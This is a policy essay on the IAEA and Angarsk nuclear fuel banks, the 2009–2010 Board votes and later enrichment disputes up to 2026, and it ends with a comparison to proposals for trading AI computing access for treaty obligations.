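Egypt was the kind of newcomer for which the sponsors had designed the banks. In October 2007 President Mubarak announced that it would build several nuclear power stations, and in June 2009 the government hired an international consultant for the first of them. Egypt had no enrichment plant, so it would have to import the fuel.

Egypt's foreign minister, Ahmed Aboul Gheit, explained the government's position soon after the 2007 announcement, in a speech read by his deputy, Ramzy Ezzeldin Ramzy. Reuters quotes him as saying that constraints beyond those in the treaties could leave developing countries "permanently dependent on developed countries" for nuclear energy. Egypt would not sign the Additional Protocol or accept any other extra obligation, and the NPT did not forbid it to enrich uranium. AP's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN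 nuclear protocols for stricter inspections* reports that Ramzy also complained that exporters were demanding promises not to enrich before they would sell fuel. He said Egypt would accept no new obligations while Israel chose to stay out of the NPT.

Suppliers really were asking states to give up enrichment at that time. The reserve Egypt voted on two years later did not require this, so the speech explains the suspicion better than it explains the vote. Suppliers could still put the condition into a reactor contract, though, and Reuters mentioned experts who thought the United States might help Egypt with its programme if Egypt gave up enrichment and signed the protocol.

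Egypt's delegate, Mr Younis, spoke about Israel at the General Conference in September 2009 and did not mention fuel banks, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2010). He argued that nobody should try to make the Additional Protocol universal until every state had accepted comprehensive safeguards. He also said that one state's arsenal "entitled the other States to seek some means of countering the threat". He may have meant diplomacy, but the remark would not have reassured a supplier wondering whether enrichment in Egypt would stay peaceful.

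A fuel bank would not have changed Israel's position, and it would have imposed no duty on Egypt unless Egypt asked for fuel. Linking the fuel bank to Israel makes sense only as a bargaining stance, in which Egypt withholds its consent from every new non-proliferation measure until somebody does something about Israel. Egypt had some reason to think this necessary, since, as Younis pointed out, the General Conference had first called for comprehensive safeguards throughout the Middle East 17 years earlier, with no result.

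### South Africa: proposals that only suppliers had made

South Africa's position is the hardest of the four to explain, because it agreed with the United States on so much. Its energy minister, Dipuo Peters, praised the Additional Protocol at the General Conference as "a highly effective instrument", while Brazil, Argentina and Egypt would not sign one. Minty opened the Pretoria talks by calling NTI's offer of money for a fuel bank a heartening development, but told Robert Einhorn, the chief American negotiator, that the G-77 and the Non-Aligned Movement considered any decision on such a bank premature.

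Minty pointed out that all the proposals had come from suppliers rather than from countries that would receive the fuel. This encouraged the belief that their real purpose was to deny developing countries technology. Some developing countries felt that the West was "holding developing countries to the gun" to get a quick decision. Several had also asked whether any supplier government was thinking of ordering its companies to break fuel contracts, but no supplier government had answered.

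Einhorn's reply cannot have helped much. He said that governments would rarely interrupt supply, and might do so when a customer had not met its non-proliferation obligations. But an open safeguards case made a customer ineligible, so the bank would be unavailable in most of the cases the Americans expected. The American delegation complained, fairly, that the most sceptical countries had not attended the IAEA's many meetings on the subject. Minty said these countries felt bound by positions they had worked out with others.

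Peters also told the General Conference that South Africa's state nuclear corporation was studying the main stages of the fuel cycle, to secure fuel for the country's future reactors and to compete on the world market. It was building laboratories and facilities to "re-establish fuel cycle operations". The apartheid government had enriched uranium both for Safari-1 and for six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled before joining the NPT in 1991. South Africa's uranium mines and its experience of an American fuel embargo gave it further reasons to keep the option of enrichment open.

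South Africa was blocking tighter controls on enrichment technology in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree common rules for nuclear sales. Its officials told Einhorn that, as the only African member, they found it politically difficult to belong to a body that outsiders accused of denying developing countries their rights. This fits the March announcement by South Africa's Department of Foreign Affairs (2009) that the country would be "vigilant" about developing states' access to nuclear energy and advanced technology. The department made the announcement during the election for a new IAEA director general, in which Minty was a candidate. According to ISS Today's *Why the IAEA Director General's visit to South Africa matters* (2013), he lost after six rounds of voting to Yukiya Amano of Japan, whose support came mostly from industrialised states. The contest cannot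 have made agreement between the two camps easier, but the cable contains no evidence that it decided South Africa's vote.

Much less is on record about the other four opponents. Venezuela's delegate told the General Conference that supply mechanisms raised economic, financial and security concerns that their sponsors had not addressed. Pakistan is outside the NPT and so had no Article IV right to defend, but it may have resented rules that required comprehensive safeguards. Cuba and Malaysia had no power reactors.

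Cuba and Malaysia had both led the Non-Aligned Movement. South Africa, Malaysia, Cuba and Egypt chaired it in turn from 1998 to 2012. A state that has spent years drafting and defending a group's position has more to lose by abandoning it than an ordinary member such as Peru.

### The developing states that wanted a bank

The United Arab Emirates and Kuwait had pledged money to the IAEA bank, and the Emirates also co-sponsored the resolution of December 2010. Neither had an enrichment programme, and the Emirates had announced in 2008 that it would not start one. A country that has already decided to import its fuel gains insurance from a bank and gives up nothing. An American official told Horner that some governments supported the plan as an "insurance policy", even though the United States cared mainly about non-proliferation. Both Gulf states were also neighbours of Iran and probably liked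 a scheme that made national enrichment look unnecessary.

Chile made the importer's case most clearly. Its diplomat Alfredo Labbé told a conference in Rio de Janeiro in late 2009 that Chile did not need its own nuclear programme but did need access to nuclear energy and fuel. He supported fuel assurances and wanted them to work through incentives. Chile joined the Board the next year and voted yes.

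Kenya took longer to support a fuel bank. At the General Conference in September 2009, its delegate strongly supported the "inalienable right" of all states to use atomic energy, in the same terms as the objectors. He also asked for the IAEA's help with nuclear plants to produce another 1,000 megawatts. Kenya abstained on Angarsk and then supported the IAEA bank. It gave no public explanation, but a bank of this size is most useful to a country that wants one large reactor.

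Kazakhstan was not on the Board for either vote. It had told the IAEA in May 2009 that it "could consider" hosting the bank, and no other country had offered by the time of the second vote. It mined a great deal of uranium and was already Russia's partner at Angarsk, so hosting the bank would add to its standing in the nuclear industry. Kazakhstan may have valued the right to enrich as highly as Brazil did, since it had refused to give up that right when Russia first drafted the rules for the Angarsk centre, but it was still interested in hosting the bank.

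India changed its position more than any other country. It walked out in June 2009, abstained that November and voted yes in December 2010, even though it could not draw fuel from the bank because the rules required comprehensive safeguards. In its explanation of vote, India said it would like to take part in such schemes "as a supplier state". This was a claim to status as much as to business, since it put India among the countries that provide fuel. A State Department official told Horner that the vote showed a new level of cooperation with the United States. Four weeks before the vote, President Obama had visited Delhi and backed India's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. No document connects the visit to the vote, but India had much more to gain that autumn from American goodwill than from another protest.

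Russia's interest in a good reputation as a supplier was easier to see. Sergei Kirienko, the head of its nuclear industry, told the General Conference that Russia had signed some 40 nuclear cooperation agreements in two years. He said that an assured supply would meet the concerns of states that did not want to depend entirely on the political situation, which for many of them would mean politics in Moscow.

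### Which explanation fits the votes?

**An interest in enriching uranium** explains why some states led the opposition. Five developing countries on the Board in 2009, not counting China, which already sold enrichment, had an enrichment programme or were studying one. Four of them, Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa, voted against Angarsk, and India abstained. Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia and Venezuela also voted against it, though they had nothing to protect except perhaps the option of enriching one day. States with an interest in enriching didn't always vote the same way either. India and Brazil both hoped to become suppliers, but in 2010 India voted yes and Brazil abstained. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had exempted India from a trade ban in 2008, while Brazil still worried that new rules would disadvantage it.

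**Grievance over unequal obligations** explains Egypt's position better than anything to do with uranium, but it was too widespread to predict how a government would vote. Switzerland's delegate told the same General Conference that states with sensitive technology must not use non-proliferation as a pretext to hold back those without it. He said the exemption for India had tainted the discussion with double standards, and that many saw an economic motive behind the proposals. Much of his speech could have come from the G-77, yet Switzerland voted for Angarsk ten weeks later. Brazil wanted an exemption of its own, which also suggests that unequal rules bothered it less when they worked in its favour.

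The remaining explanation is **bargaining over precedent**. On this account, the objectors withheld their consent because they hoped to get something for it, or feared that giving it away would weaken them in the next negotiation. Marcos de Azambuja, a former deputy foreign minister of Brazil, came close to admitting this at the Rio conference, though he was speaking about the Additional Protocol. He said that he personally supported the protocol but that Brazil was "holding out" on behalf of all the non-nuclear-weapon states, and he could not say what it was holding out for.

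In Brazil, Mourão made steps towards disarmament by the nuclear powers a precondition for considering the protocol, according to the U.S. State Department's *Visit of WMD Coordinator Samore to Brasilia*. At the 2010 NPT review conference, the Brazilian government called on those powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, to give binding security guarantees to states without them, and to stop developing new ones. A country that wants concessions of that size will not agree to a fuel bank without getting something in return, even if it expects the bank to do little harm.

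Bargaining also fits how opposition softened. The wording on rights cannot explain the change alone, because the Angarsk resolution already stated that members' rights under Article IV "will in no way be affected", and eight states still voted against it. The 2010 plan repeated the assurance at greater length, but by then the Board had approved one fuel bank, and voting against another could no longer prevent the precedent. Abstaining kept the objection on record and annoyed fewer people.

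Members had also had a year to think, the IAEA, not Russia, would own the uranium, and the Americans had lobbied harder. Two votes are too few to separate these causes. Egypt's vote would have been the most useful test, since its grievance had nothing to do with the bank's terms, but it was no longer on the Board.

Brazil did eventually gain something by holding out. In 2011, after more than six years of negotiation, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on new conditions for selling enrichment technology. The Brazilian government welcomed the result as especially important because the group had recognised the safeguards agreement that Brazil and Argentina share with the IAEA. The two countries could meet the new conditions without signing an Additional Protocol, which was close to the exemption Mourão had described to the Americans in February 2009.

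## Did the fuel banks restrict enrichment, as their critics feared?

Critics warned in 2009 and 2010 that the banks would dissuade states from enriching, that formal limits would follow, and that governments would cite assured supply as a reason why other countries should not have enrichment plants. By late 2026 there was little sign that the banks had dissuaded any state. Formal limits and arguments based on assured supply had both appeared, but they came from governments acting outside the banks, and several were older than the banks.

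### Two reserves that nobody has used

The IAEA took nine years after the Board's approval to fill the bank with uranium. It signed the host agreement with Kazakhstan in 2015, and the storage building at Oskemen opened in August 2017. In 2018, Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national uranium company, and France's Orano won a tender to supply the uranium. The first shipment arrived in October 2019. The second completed the stock on 10 December, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*, and the bank began operating the same day.

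The donors paid roughly what they had pledged, according to figures from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, and Kazakhstan added $400,000 and contributions in kind. The IAEA ended up with 90 tonnes of LEU, more than the 60 to 80 planned in 2010, partly because uranium prices had fallen.

Nobody has asked for any uranium from the IAEA's bank, according to the plant that stores it (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). Russia's reserve at Angarsk has been fully stocked since December 2010, and there is no public record of a withdrawal from it either.

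A fuel reserve may be useful even if no one draws on it. *Fully Stocked and Operational*, Jawerth's account of the opening for the IAEA, describes the bank as a "mechanism of last resort", so it should stay full as long as the market works. The bank may also have discouraged a supplier from cutting off a customer, since the threat is weaker if the customer can get fuel elsewhere. Or the banks may be so hard to draw on that no state in trouble would qualify, as the Brazilian official Fabio Simão Alves suspected in 2009. In all three cases the uranium would still be in storage, so the lack of withdrawals cannot show who was right.

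### Did any state decide not to enrich?

No government appears to have named either bank as its reason for not enriching. The United Arab Emirates looks like the best candidate, because it gave up enrichment and helped pay for the IAEA bank, but it had decided against enrichment by 2008, before the Board approved either bank.

Saudi Arabia is a better test, because its policy changed while the banks were being set up. In 2008 it signed a non-binding memorandum with the United States, saying it intended to rely on the international fuel market "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing". The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) cites both the memorandum and a 2019 statement by the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman: "We want to go for the full cycle". The IAEA filled its bank that same year. In January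 2023 the prince said the kingdom planned to use its own uranium to make LEU.

Saudi Arabia became more interested in enrichment as the supply guarantees became firmer. That does not make the guarantees worthless, because the kingdom had motives that no fuel bank could address. It wants to use its uranium deposits, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that it will have to get a nuclear weapon if Iran does.

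Most newcomers to nuclear power still import their fuel, as supporters of the banks can fairly point out. Egypt, which voted against the Angarsk reserve, later ordered four reactors from Russia together with a long-term fuel contract. But this is stronger evidence for the appeal of a good contract than of a bank. A reactor builder that also promises fuel will deliver finished assemblies, which neither bank does, and the buyer does not have to prove that everyone else has refused to sell. The buyer also becomes more dependent on one supplier, a risk that Egypt warned about in 2007 but evidently decided to accept.

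### The 2011 rules on selling enrichment plants

In June 2011, six months after the Board approved the IAEA bank, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. This was the first formal limit after the votes, and critics who had predicted that supply guarantees would lead to restrictions might have felt vindicated.

Under the group's guidelines, members should now sell such technology only to NPT parties that fully comply with their safeguards obligations. The buyer should have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Until it has a protocol, it may instead rely on safeguards that include a regional system of accounting and control approved by the IAEA's Board. This alternative was designed for Brazil and Argentina, which have a joint inspection agency.

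The two countries could get this exception because both belong to the group, which decides by consensus. They could wait until the other members needed their agreement, whereas on the IAEA's Board they would have had to win a vote. South Africa also belonged to the group and had resisted tighter rules, but it had no regional inspection system, so the exception did little for it. South Africa did not need an exception, because it had accepted the protocol.

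The criteria did not grow out of the fuel banks. Members had argued about them for more than six years, so the talks began before NTI pledged its money in September 2006 and before Russia proposed its reserve in 2007. The criteria are a milder version of the export ban that President Bush proposed in 2004, and the fuel banks are a milder version of the offer he made with it. Both reflect an older preference, since the group's first guidelines, which Goodman dates to 1977, already called for suppliers to encourage multinational participation as an alternative to national enrichment plants.

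The critics were right that the same governments were supporting fuel banks and restricting sales of enrichment technology for the same purpose. A supplier can more easily defend its refusal to sell centrifuges if the customer has a secure source of fuel. But suppliers could already point to a well-functioning fuel market, and the banks added only a small emergency stock to it.

The criteria also restrict sales, not enrichment itself. Brazil, for example, developed its own centrifuges and still uses them. Enrichment is much harder for a state without that expertise, and a rule on exports may affect such a state almost as much as a ban on plants would.

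### No enrichment for the Emirates, a study for Saudi Arabia

American law requires a formal agreement with the importing country, known as a 123 agreement, before US companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel there. The law does not require that country to give up enrichment, but the United States can ask for this in the negotiations. The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates allows the United States to end cooperation if the Emirates acquires an enrichment or reprocessing plant or does related work on its territory.

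The United Arab Emirates' 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States is the clearest case of a state legally committing not to enrich, but the commitment had nothing to do with the banks' rules. The two governments signed the agreement before the IAEA Board had approved either bank. The Emirates gave up enrichment in return for American nuclear cooperation, which was worth far more to it than a claim on an emergency reserve.

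The agreement then became a model, as the critics might have expected. Many members of Congress wanted other countries to accept the same terms, which became known as the "gold standard". Successive administrations asked Saudi Arabia to accept wider inspections or forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Talks began in 2012 and made little progress for years, largely because of these conditions.

In July 2026 the United States dropped its demand that Saudi Arabia renounce enrichment. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom would be commercially viable. If so, one option is for the United States to build and run the plant itself, so that Saudi staff would not have direct access to the technology. If not, Saudi Arabia may enrich on its own or with another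 foreign partner after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Davenport cites. The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under a nuclear cooperation agreement.

*The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the documents sent to Congress on 24 August permit enrichment up to 20 percent. Instead of requiring an Additional Protocol, they rely on a bilateral arrangement that appears to cover only sites where the two countries work together. The association, which opposes these terms, adds that two letters on how to carry out the agreement remain classified and probably contain more about enrichment.

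President Trump has made the position less clear. The day after the signing, he wrote that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, and that there would be "no enrichment of material". Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner* points out that he may have meant enrichment to weapons grade or enrichment of any kind. Neither condition is in the text that went to Congress. On 3 December, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, expected the agreement to enter into force later that month, but warned that the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could still make it difficult to carry out.

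Supporters of assured supply can use the feasibility study to make an economic case. Saudi Arabia plans to build two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each. They would need roughly 390,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, at the usual rate of about 140,000 SWU per 1,000 megawatts. That is less than one percent of the world's commercial capacity in 2022. A new plant of that size would have to compete with much larger ones whose owners paid for them long ago. A purely commercial study might well favor buying fuel. But the kingdom could still enrich after a delay, so the study is a weak restraint on a government that wants a plant for other reasons.

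From this record, fuel banks do not appear to have led steadily to legal limits on enrichment. The United States was the largest government donor to the IAEA bank, yet sixteen years later it signed an agreement that could help Saudi Arabia start enriching uranium. In AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026), Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies called the American willingness to share sensitive technology without the usual level of inspection "a revolutionary new approach".

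The record does support the complaint about unequal treatment. The Emirates accepted a stricter agreement than Saudi Arabia did, and the United States was at war with Iran, partly over enrichment, when it signed the Saudi deal. Ali Zeinivand, a spokesman for Iran's interior ministry, said that "America has a history of discrimination" (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026, *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*). Iran's safeguards record gives other governments a reason to treat it differently, but doesn't explain why Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince has talked openly about matching an Iranian bomb, should get easier terms than the Emirates.

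### Free fuel for Iran

The American negotiations with Iran in February 2026 came closest to the critics' third prediction. Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel, and US officials saw no civilian need for Iran to make its own. They offered fuel in return for an end to enrichment.

Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said the United States had offered to pay for Iran's fuel if Iran stopped all enrichment for ten years, but that Iran flatly rejected the offer, according to Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on ‘inalienable right’* (2026). Iran International also reports that Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, described a larger package that included sanctions relief and a joint civil nuclear programme with American investment, but would have required Iran to dismantle its enrichment plants permanently.

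The two officials' accounts differ on whether the American demand was for ten years or permanent. Both spoke after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, when they had reason to make the rejected offer sound generous. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, published before the attack, supports Leavitt's version on this point. It reports that American officials insisted on a permanent agreement and on dismantling three sites, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

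Iran also made offers. Four Iranian officials described a plan to suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a consortium of countries in the region that would share an enrichment programme. Iran would keep enriching to 1.5 percent for medical research and dilute its 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in stages. Another official told Reuters that Iran would consider sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad. In return, Iran wanted an end to sanctions and American recognition of its right to "peaceful nuclear enrichment", according to Mint's *Iran signals willingness to make nuclear concessions in exchange for sanctions relief*.

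Iran was therefore prepared to stop most enrichment for several years, but would not accept that the United States could deny it the right to resume. If Witkoff's version is correct, the two sides were five to seven years apart on the length of a pause; if Leavitt's is, they disagreed about whether Iran could ever enrich again, which no amount of free fuel would have settled. Witkoff said the Iranians had called the fuel offer "an assault", according to JNS, an American news agency that covers Israel and the Jewish world. A government that has defended a technology for decades, under sanctions, may find the offer of a free substitute humiliating.

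Like Bush's 2004 proposal, the offer was fuel in exchange for giving up enrichment. It did not involve the IAEA bank, and could not have, because the bank excludes any state with an open safeguards case before the Board, and the Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025. Iran also had a supplier in Russia, so it could not have shown that fuel was unavailable elsewhere. The bank's promise to respect national enrichment therefore did not help Iran, the state under the most pressure over its enrichment.

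A shared plant might have been a better compromise than a fuel guarantee, because Iran could have taken part in enrichment without controlling all of it. Goodman argues that voluntary supply arrangements can help resolve cases of non-compliance, and cites a June 2025 proposal by Frank von Hippel and three colleagues for a consortium in the Persian Gulf. But a consortium does not resolve the dispute over where to put the plant. Iran's government could seize a plant on its own territory in a crisis, while a plant elsewhere would leave Iran dependent on its partners, much as it was as a part-owner of Eurodif.

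Military attacks restricted Iranian enrichment more than any of these offers did. The United States and Israel bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in June 2025, and Witkoff maintains that the bombing destroyed all three sites, which Iran has not acknowledged. The attacks also made the remaining programme harder to inspect. A year later, after three months of renewed war, the IAEA still could not verify Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium, according to Shafaq News. The agency said this material would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

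The demand for zero enrichment softened for a time. In May 2026 Trump suggested he might accept a 20-year suspension (Arms Control Today's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA bank, said it was willing to take Iran's highly enriched uranium under a deal (Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026)). The two sides reached a ceasefire in June, but fighting resumed 15 days later.

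The United States and Iran were no closer to an agreement by November. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said a fair formula on enrichment was possible as part of a wider settlement, but ruled out sending the stockpile abroad. Two months earlier, unnamed sources had told The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026) that Iran was offering to dilute the stockpile and send it abroad. On 15 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said Iran would neither suspend nor reduce enrichment to get an agreement, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

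Araghchi explained his caution by asking what an agreement was worth if somebody violated it two months later and the war resumed. The same doubt would apply to a fuel contract, because a state that expects the other side to break a ceasefire will not expect it to deliver uranium for ten years.

Non-aligned governments have defended Iran's rights more consistently than its conduct. The NAM condemned Israel's attack in June 2025. But in the Board's vote on Iran's non-compliance the day before the attack, Burkina Faso was the only NAM member to join Russia and China in opposing the resolution. Egypt, India and South Africa abstained, as did Brazil, and Argentina voted in favour. The 2009 coalition against the Angarsk reserve was more united, perhaps because governments could oppose that reserve without appearing to excuse anyone's secret nuclear work.

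### Would it have gone differently without the banks?

Other efforts to limit enrichment were under way before the Board first voted, and none of them depended on whether it approved the two proposals. The suppliers had been negotiating their export criteria since at least 2005. In the summer of 2006, the UN Security Council first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and six governments offered Iran guaranteed fuel and a part in an enrichment venture in Russia. The Emirates had decided against enrichment by 2008.

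The banks could still have given governments a convenient argument against new enrichment plants. An American negotiator could have told Saudi Arabia that it didn't need a plant because 90 tonnes of uranium were stored in Kazakhstan. Perhaps somebody did so in private. In public, governments have pointed to the commercial market or to direct offers of fuel, both of which could supply more than a reserve that can refuel one large reactor about three times.

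The critics have a stronger case if they treat the banks as an early sign of what the sponsors wanted, rather than as the cause of what followed. The 2010 plan promised that members' rights would remain intact, but that promise covered only the bank's own rules, not its donors' other dealings. The United States kept the promise with respect to the bank, but separately demanded that Iran give up enrichment, offered it fuel in return and bombed its plants. A Brazilian or Egyptian diplomat who distrusted the promise in 2010 was wrong about the bank, but largely right that the promise would do little to restrain the bank's main government sponsor.

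Supporters can answer that this is a reason to want more arrangements like the IAEA bank. Its conditions are public, apply to every member and do not require anyone to give up enrichment. The pressure came through reactor exports, sanctions and military force, which single governments or small groups controlled. If the objectors had blocked the bank, they would have removed the least coercive instrument and left the others in place.

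The Emirates may soon provide a further test. Under its 2009 agreement with the United States, its terms must be "no less favorable" than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East, and it can ask for talks on changing them. The United States only has to consult, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the Emirates has no automatic right to the Saudi terms. If it asks for them and gets them, the state that most clearly fitted the sponsors' hopes, and gave 10 million dollars to the bank, will regain the option to enrich.

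## What would states be offered in return for not building their own AI computing capacity?

Researchers who write about controlling advanced AI have proposed several trades in which a state would get chips, computing time or access to AI systems in return for accepting rules. Most of the rules concern how the state regulates and uses computing power. Hardly any proposal asks a state to do without its own computing capacity, and no government appears to have publicly offered computing power on that condition. An AI version of President Bush's 2004 fuel offer is therefore hypothetical, though parts of it exist in draft treaties and export rules.

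### Why compute might be a point of control

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. To train a large model, a developer links thousands of specialised chips and has them process data for weeks or months. The chips gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers measure the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

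*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and finds that most rely on limits on training compute. To show that such limits are practical, it cites *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to ship chips, and an inspector can count them. Software has none of these properties, since anyone can copy it.

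Chip production is also very concentrated. Belfield notes that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Ownership is concentrated too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips AI needs.

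Control over compute is incomplete, however. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Justice Department. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note that Google DeepMind researchers trained a model across distant chips with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them, which makes it less useful to limit the size of any one cluster. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, others can run it on their own machines. Chip suppliers therefore have much more influence over who trains new models than over who uses existing ones.

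### What a remote user gets

A customer with remote compute access rents chips in somebody else's data centre, sends a program and data over the network, and receives the results. It can train its own model this way. Unless the host prevents it, the customer can then copy the weights and run the model at home on fewer chips than training required.

Companies also sell a more limited service that they call access. The customer uses an application programming interface (API) to send questions to a finished model and get back answers, but cannot see or copy the model's weights. A government offered "AI access" would need to know which of the two services it would get.

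In both cases the host keeps the chips, knows who the customer is and how much compute the customer uses, and can end the service. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) treats cloud companies as intermediaries through which governments could regulate AI. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed include having these companies refuse service to unlicensed developers. A contract could promise uninterrupted service, but the host's government could still order the company to stop.

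A state that buys reactor fuel is less exposed to a supply cutoff than one that rents remote computing, because its reactor can run until the next refuelling. Computing time cannot be stored, so if a customer loses remote access during a training run, the run stops immediately. The customer keeps any weights it has copied, but it cannot train a successor model.

The host might not let the customer copy the weights either. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a technique called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. The model can then run outside approved machines only if an oversight body supplies the key. They expect the technique to need one to five years of research.

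Buying the chips would not necessarily give a state full control. Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe an "offline licence", which allows a chip a fixed number of operations before its owner has to ask for more. The licensing authority could refuse if, for example, the chip had moved to a prohibited country. Manufacturers could add this licensing to existing chips by updating their built-in software, although a well-resourced owner might be able to remove it. Gomes cites a warning by Lennart Heim, a leading compute policy researcher, that a remote off-switch could put off even allied buyers.

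### Access that leaves national capacity alone

Offers of compute differ mainly in what the recipient must do in return. A state might have to give up its national capacity, though most of the academic proposals would let it keep that capacity under regulation and inspection. Commercial exporters attach conditions to how buyers use the chips, and public schemes share compute without requiring changes in national policy.

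Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" is the most explicit attempt to copy the NPT. A participating state would regulate the largest training runs at home, track its most advanced chips and meet safeguards set by a new international AI agency. In return it could import those chips in large quantities, which other states could do only if they joined later and complied. Suppliers would keep their leverage because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that had stockpiled one generation would still need the next.

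The agreement resembles the NPT's safeguards condition on nuclear exports. It wouldn't require states to renounce their own computing capacity, and a state in good standing could build as large a cluster as it could afford. Belfield still expects critics to object that the agreement divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not, and he names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers who might resent it. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that China, which they cut off from advanced chips, would at least gain a way to get them back. An excluded state would therefore be better off under the agreement than under the controls, though the division could still be unfair.

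The agreement would also need few founders. Belfield places the critical companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These five could start without the consent of any importing state, whereas the fuel banks needed a majority on the IAEA's Board. Heim and colleagues describe a similar "club approach", in which access to the best chips depends on following the club's oversight rules. They think getting other countries to join would take substantial diplomacy and economic incentives, and note that India, Britain and Japan were already looking at ways to build more computing capacity of their own.

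Gomes comes closest to describing compute as a shared supply that a state can lose. He proposes a body, modelled partly on the IAEA, that would verify large training runs using records the chips produce. A state that broke the rules would first have to correct the violation under closer monitoring. If it continued, it would lose its certification, and for serious or repeated violations other states could impose export controls and cut it off from "governed compute pools". He says his initial rules would not restrict what anyone may build or train, so a state could use the pools and still have its own data centres.

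He also tries to limit the host's power by requiring several parties to authorise any shutdown with cryptographic signatures, so that no single government or company could trigger one. Regional bodies such as Mercosur or the African Union would check compliance, much as Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities. But the signatures would control only the commands that the chips are built to obey, so a government could still cut the cable or electricity to a data centre on its territory.

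*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a different trade, in which states would join a "Frontier AI Collaborative" and use its safe technology. In exchange, they might agree to stricter regulation or limits on military AI. That would be a real sacrifice for some governments, but they would be giving up a use of AI rather than the means to develop it.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) surveys such trades more broadly. States with advanced AI could share resources such as compute, access to finished systems, or money. They could also make these benefits conditional on compliance with safety rules, though Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states might use such conditions to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. They distinguish two reasons for sharing. One is economic growth in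 poorer countries, which remote compute could support. The other is technological self-determination, which requires giving these countries the resources to shape AI development themselves. A state that accepted remote compute in return for promising not to build its own capacity might therefore gain economically but lose some self-determination.

### Access that requires renunciation

Scholefield and colleagues describe several draft treaties that would require states to leave the largest training runs to a joint international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft would reserve runs above 10²³ FLOP for the laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would allow only a multinational consortium to train above 10²⁴. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 200 times Bilge's threshold for the joint laboratory and about 20 times Miotti and Wasil's, so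 national programmes would have to stay far below that scale.

Scholefield and colleagues list participation in joint research and a share of AI resources and technologies as ways to attract signatories. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a joint laboratory could license organisations to offer its model in their own countries, through an API or in versions adapted to local needs. This would give a state access to a finished model, which is much less than the use of chips.

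The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

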